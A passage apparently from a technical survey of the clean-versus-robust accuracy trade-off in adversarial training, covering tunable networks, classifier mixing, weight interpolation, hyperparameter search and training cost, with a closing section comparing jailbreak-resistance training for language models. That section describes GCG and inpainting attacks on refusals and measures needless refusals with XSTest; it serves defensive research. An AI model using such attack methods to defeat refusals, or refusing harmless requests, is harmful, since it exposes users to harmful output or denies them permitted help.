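Once-for-all adversarial training (Wang, Chen and colleagues) trains a single network that takes the loss weight $w$ as an extra input. For each training image, the method draws $w$ from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, feeds it to the network and uses it to mix the clean and adversarial losses. Small added networks turn $w$ into a scale and a shift for each channel of internal features. After training, the user changes $w$ to move along the trade-off curve.

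The first attempts failed because the network's new input, $w$, had little effect. With ordinary batch normalisation, raising $w$ from 0.1 to 1 on SVHN left robust accuracy between 61.81% and 62.62% and clean accuracy below 94%. Wang, Chen and colleagues fixed this by using two sets of normalisation layers, one for $w = 0$ and one for every other value. The network then ranged from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy, close to the curve of separately trained models and above it in places. It also worked at weights not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.7.

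One training run thus replaces six or more, but the points on the curve aren't independent because they share one set of weights. A lucky run can lift the whole curve, and measuring this effect requires repeating the whole training. The tests used PGD with 7 or 20 steps and two simpler attacks, which may have overestimated robust accuracy more at some values of $w$ than at others. Later work on tunable models includes *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off between Accuracy* (2022) and *SOLAR* (2025), which uses a switchable output layer.

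**Mixing outputs.** Instead of choosing between an ordinary and a robust network at random, one can run both and average their probabilities. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) develops this idea. If the ordinary network gives class $i$ the probability $g_i(x)$ and the robust one gives it $h_i(x)$, the mixed classifier picks the class with the highest

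$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

*MixedNUTS* (2024), a later method in this line, restricts $\alpha$ to values between ½ and 1. To see why, suppose an attack makes the ordinary network completely certain of a wrong class $j$. The correct class $y$ then wins only if

$$h_y(x) - h_j(x) > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Below $\alpha = ½$ the right-hand side is more than 1, so no difference between probabilities can reach it. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the robust network needs a lead of one third. The mixture therefore keeps the robust network's prediction on attacked images where that network is confident enough, while on clean images the ordinary network can change the prediction when the robust network's confidence is low.

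In *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023), the mixed classifier halved the robust network's clean error and kept 80% of its accuracy under attack in all three cases tested. For the same reduction in clean error, the random mixture has a guarantee of keeping only some fraction below half. The ordinary network also makes some clean mistakes, so the random mixture must use it for more than half of the pictures to halve the error, and none of those pictures count as robust. Averaging probabilities gave a better curve than averaging raw scores.

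Mixing two trained networks can produce any number of points on the curve, but every prediction requires running both. A comparison with a single-network method should therefore allow that method a larger network. The attack must target the mixture as a whole, because perturbations designed for either network alone may be weak against the mixture.

**Interpolating weights.** Two networks of the same design also allow a cheaper average, of the weights themselves:

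$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B$$

Interpolating at eleven values of $t$ gives eleven models from two training runs, and each prediction still takes only one network. Unlike random choice between the two networks, interpolation doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1, but if the two sets of weights are averaged, both weights become 0 and the network always returns zero. Each interpolated model therefore needs its own test of clean and robust accuracy. Interpolation is more promising when the networks have stayed close to each other. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* describes Generalist as training one learner on the clean task and one on the robust task, and combining their weights at intervals during training.

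**Searching the settings.** A hyperparameter search doesn't make individual runs cheaper, but it can get a whole frontier out of the runs it pays for. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* varied two settings together, the training radius and the share of each batch that adversarial examples replace. These are the most robust models that a grid search of 50 trials found on SVHN, with and without a budget for the loss of clean accuracy:

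| Allowed loss of clean accuracy | Share replaced | Training radius | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 0.48 | 0.049 | 70.9 | 40.0 |
| 14 points | 0.22 | 0.032 | 85.6 | 38.3 |

Without a budget, the search lost 14.7 points of clean accuracy to gain the last 1.7 points of robust accuracy. The budget is the same kind of floor used to find Q in the invented frontier. It can also be applied as a filter after the search, so the same 50 models are enough to find the most robust one under every budget and trace an empirical frontier.

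The search needed about 50 runs to get close to its best result, and Kaulen and colleagues used 300 for each certified method, so the search suits small networks. Two methods being compared need the same number of runs, because extra runs put more lucky results on a method's frontier.

### Training time as a third axis

Methods also differ in how long they take to train. Pan and Yao's benchmark covers 21 methods, most of them fast substitutes for PGD adversarial training, with the same network, schedule and data for each. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three seeds:

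| Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54 | 48.64 | 1,824 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
| GAT | 85.10 | 49.15 | 2,876 |
| NU-AT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| PGD training | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD training, averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

Pan and Yao plot a Pareto frontier of training time against AutoAttack accuracy. GAT is not among the five methods on it because LIET is both faster and more robust. But GAT has 4.4 points more clean accuracy than LIET and only 0.84 points less robust accuracy, so leaving clean accuracy out of the comparison excludes what may be the most attractive model in the table.

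With all three measures, ten of the 21 methods are undominated. This comparison is fairer but less helpful, because each added measure gives a method another way to avoid being dominated. For example, LIET fails to dominate FGSM-CUAP only because FGSM-CUAP's clean accuracy is 0.08 points higher, and that accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.10 points. It would be clearer to draw a separate curve of clean against robust accuracy for each of a few fixed time limits.

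The benchmark has one operating point per method, so it can't show whether LIET would match GAT at another setting. Testing this is feasible, since training at five settings with three seeds each would take about 12 hours for GAT on the benchmark's hardware, compared with 29 hours for PGD training with averaged weights.

### Attack resistance and compliance in a language model

Language models have a similar trade-off. Training one to refuse harmful requests, even disguised ones, tends to make it refuse harmless requests too. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) compares training methods on both kinds of refusal. Its baseline, CAT, trains against small changes to the numerical representation of a prompt. Its new method, DAT, does the same for a much more varied set of prompts, which a second language model generates by working backwards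 from harmful answers.

In these results for Llama 3 8B, compliance was tested with XSTest, a set of harmless requests used to detect needless refusals, and robustness was tested with five attacks on 100 harmful behaviours. The GCG attack searches for a string of text that defeats the model's refusals, and inpainting generates prompts by working backwards from the answer.

| Model | Compliance (%) | GCG succeeds (%) | Inpainting succeeds (%) | Any attack succeeds (%) |
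|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0 | 39 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 46.4 | 4 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT-GCG | 45.6 | 4 | 77 | 77 |
| DAT | 46.4 | 8 | 32 | 36 |

CAT and DAT happen to have the same compliance, so we can compare them at a matched level without interpolation. At least one attack succeeds on 88 of the 100 behaviours against CAT and on 36 against DAT. The standard errors are about three and five points, far too small to explain the gap. Under GCG alone, CAT would have ranked first. On a second model, Qwen 2.5 14B, DAT has 46.4% compliance and 18% attack success, while CAT has 54.4% compliance and 93% attack success. Neither method dominates there, though few people would give up 75 points of robustness to gain eight points of compliance.

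Hu and colleagues also traced curves on Llama 3 8B by varying the number of attack steps in training and the weight on a term that keeps the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. DAT was ahead of CAT and MixAT-GCG throughout the plotted range. Those curves probably overstate DAT's lead, because they measure robustness only against inpainting, the technique that also produced its training prompts. The results for any attack at the matched point suggest that most of the lead would remain in a broader test.

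The random mixture is a poor baseline here because anyone can send a chatbot the same request again, and one of the five attacks tries many variants of a prompt until one works. Refusing 30% of all requests at random would lower the original model's compliance to the same 46.4% and block 30% of single attempts. That is more than the 12% of behaviours on which CAT withstood every attack, but the 30% doesn't account for repeated attempts.
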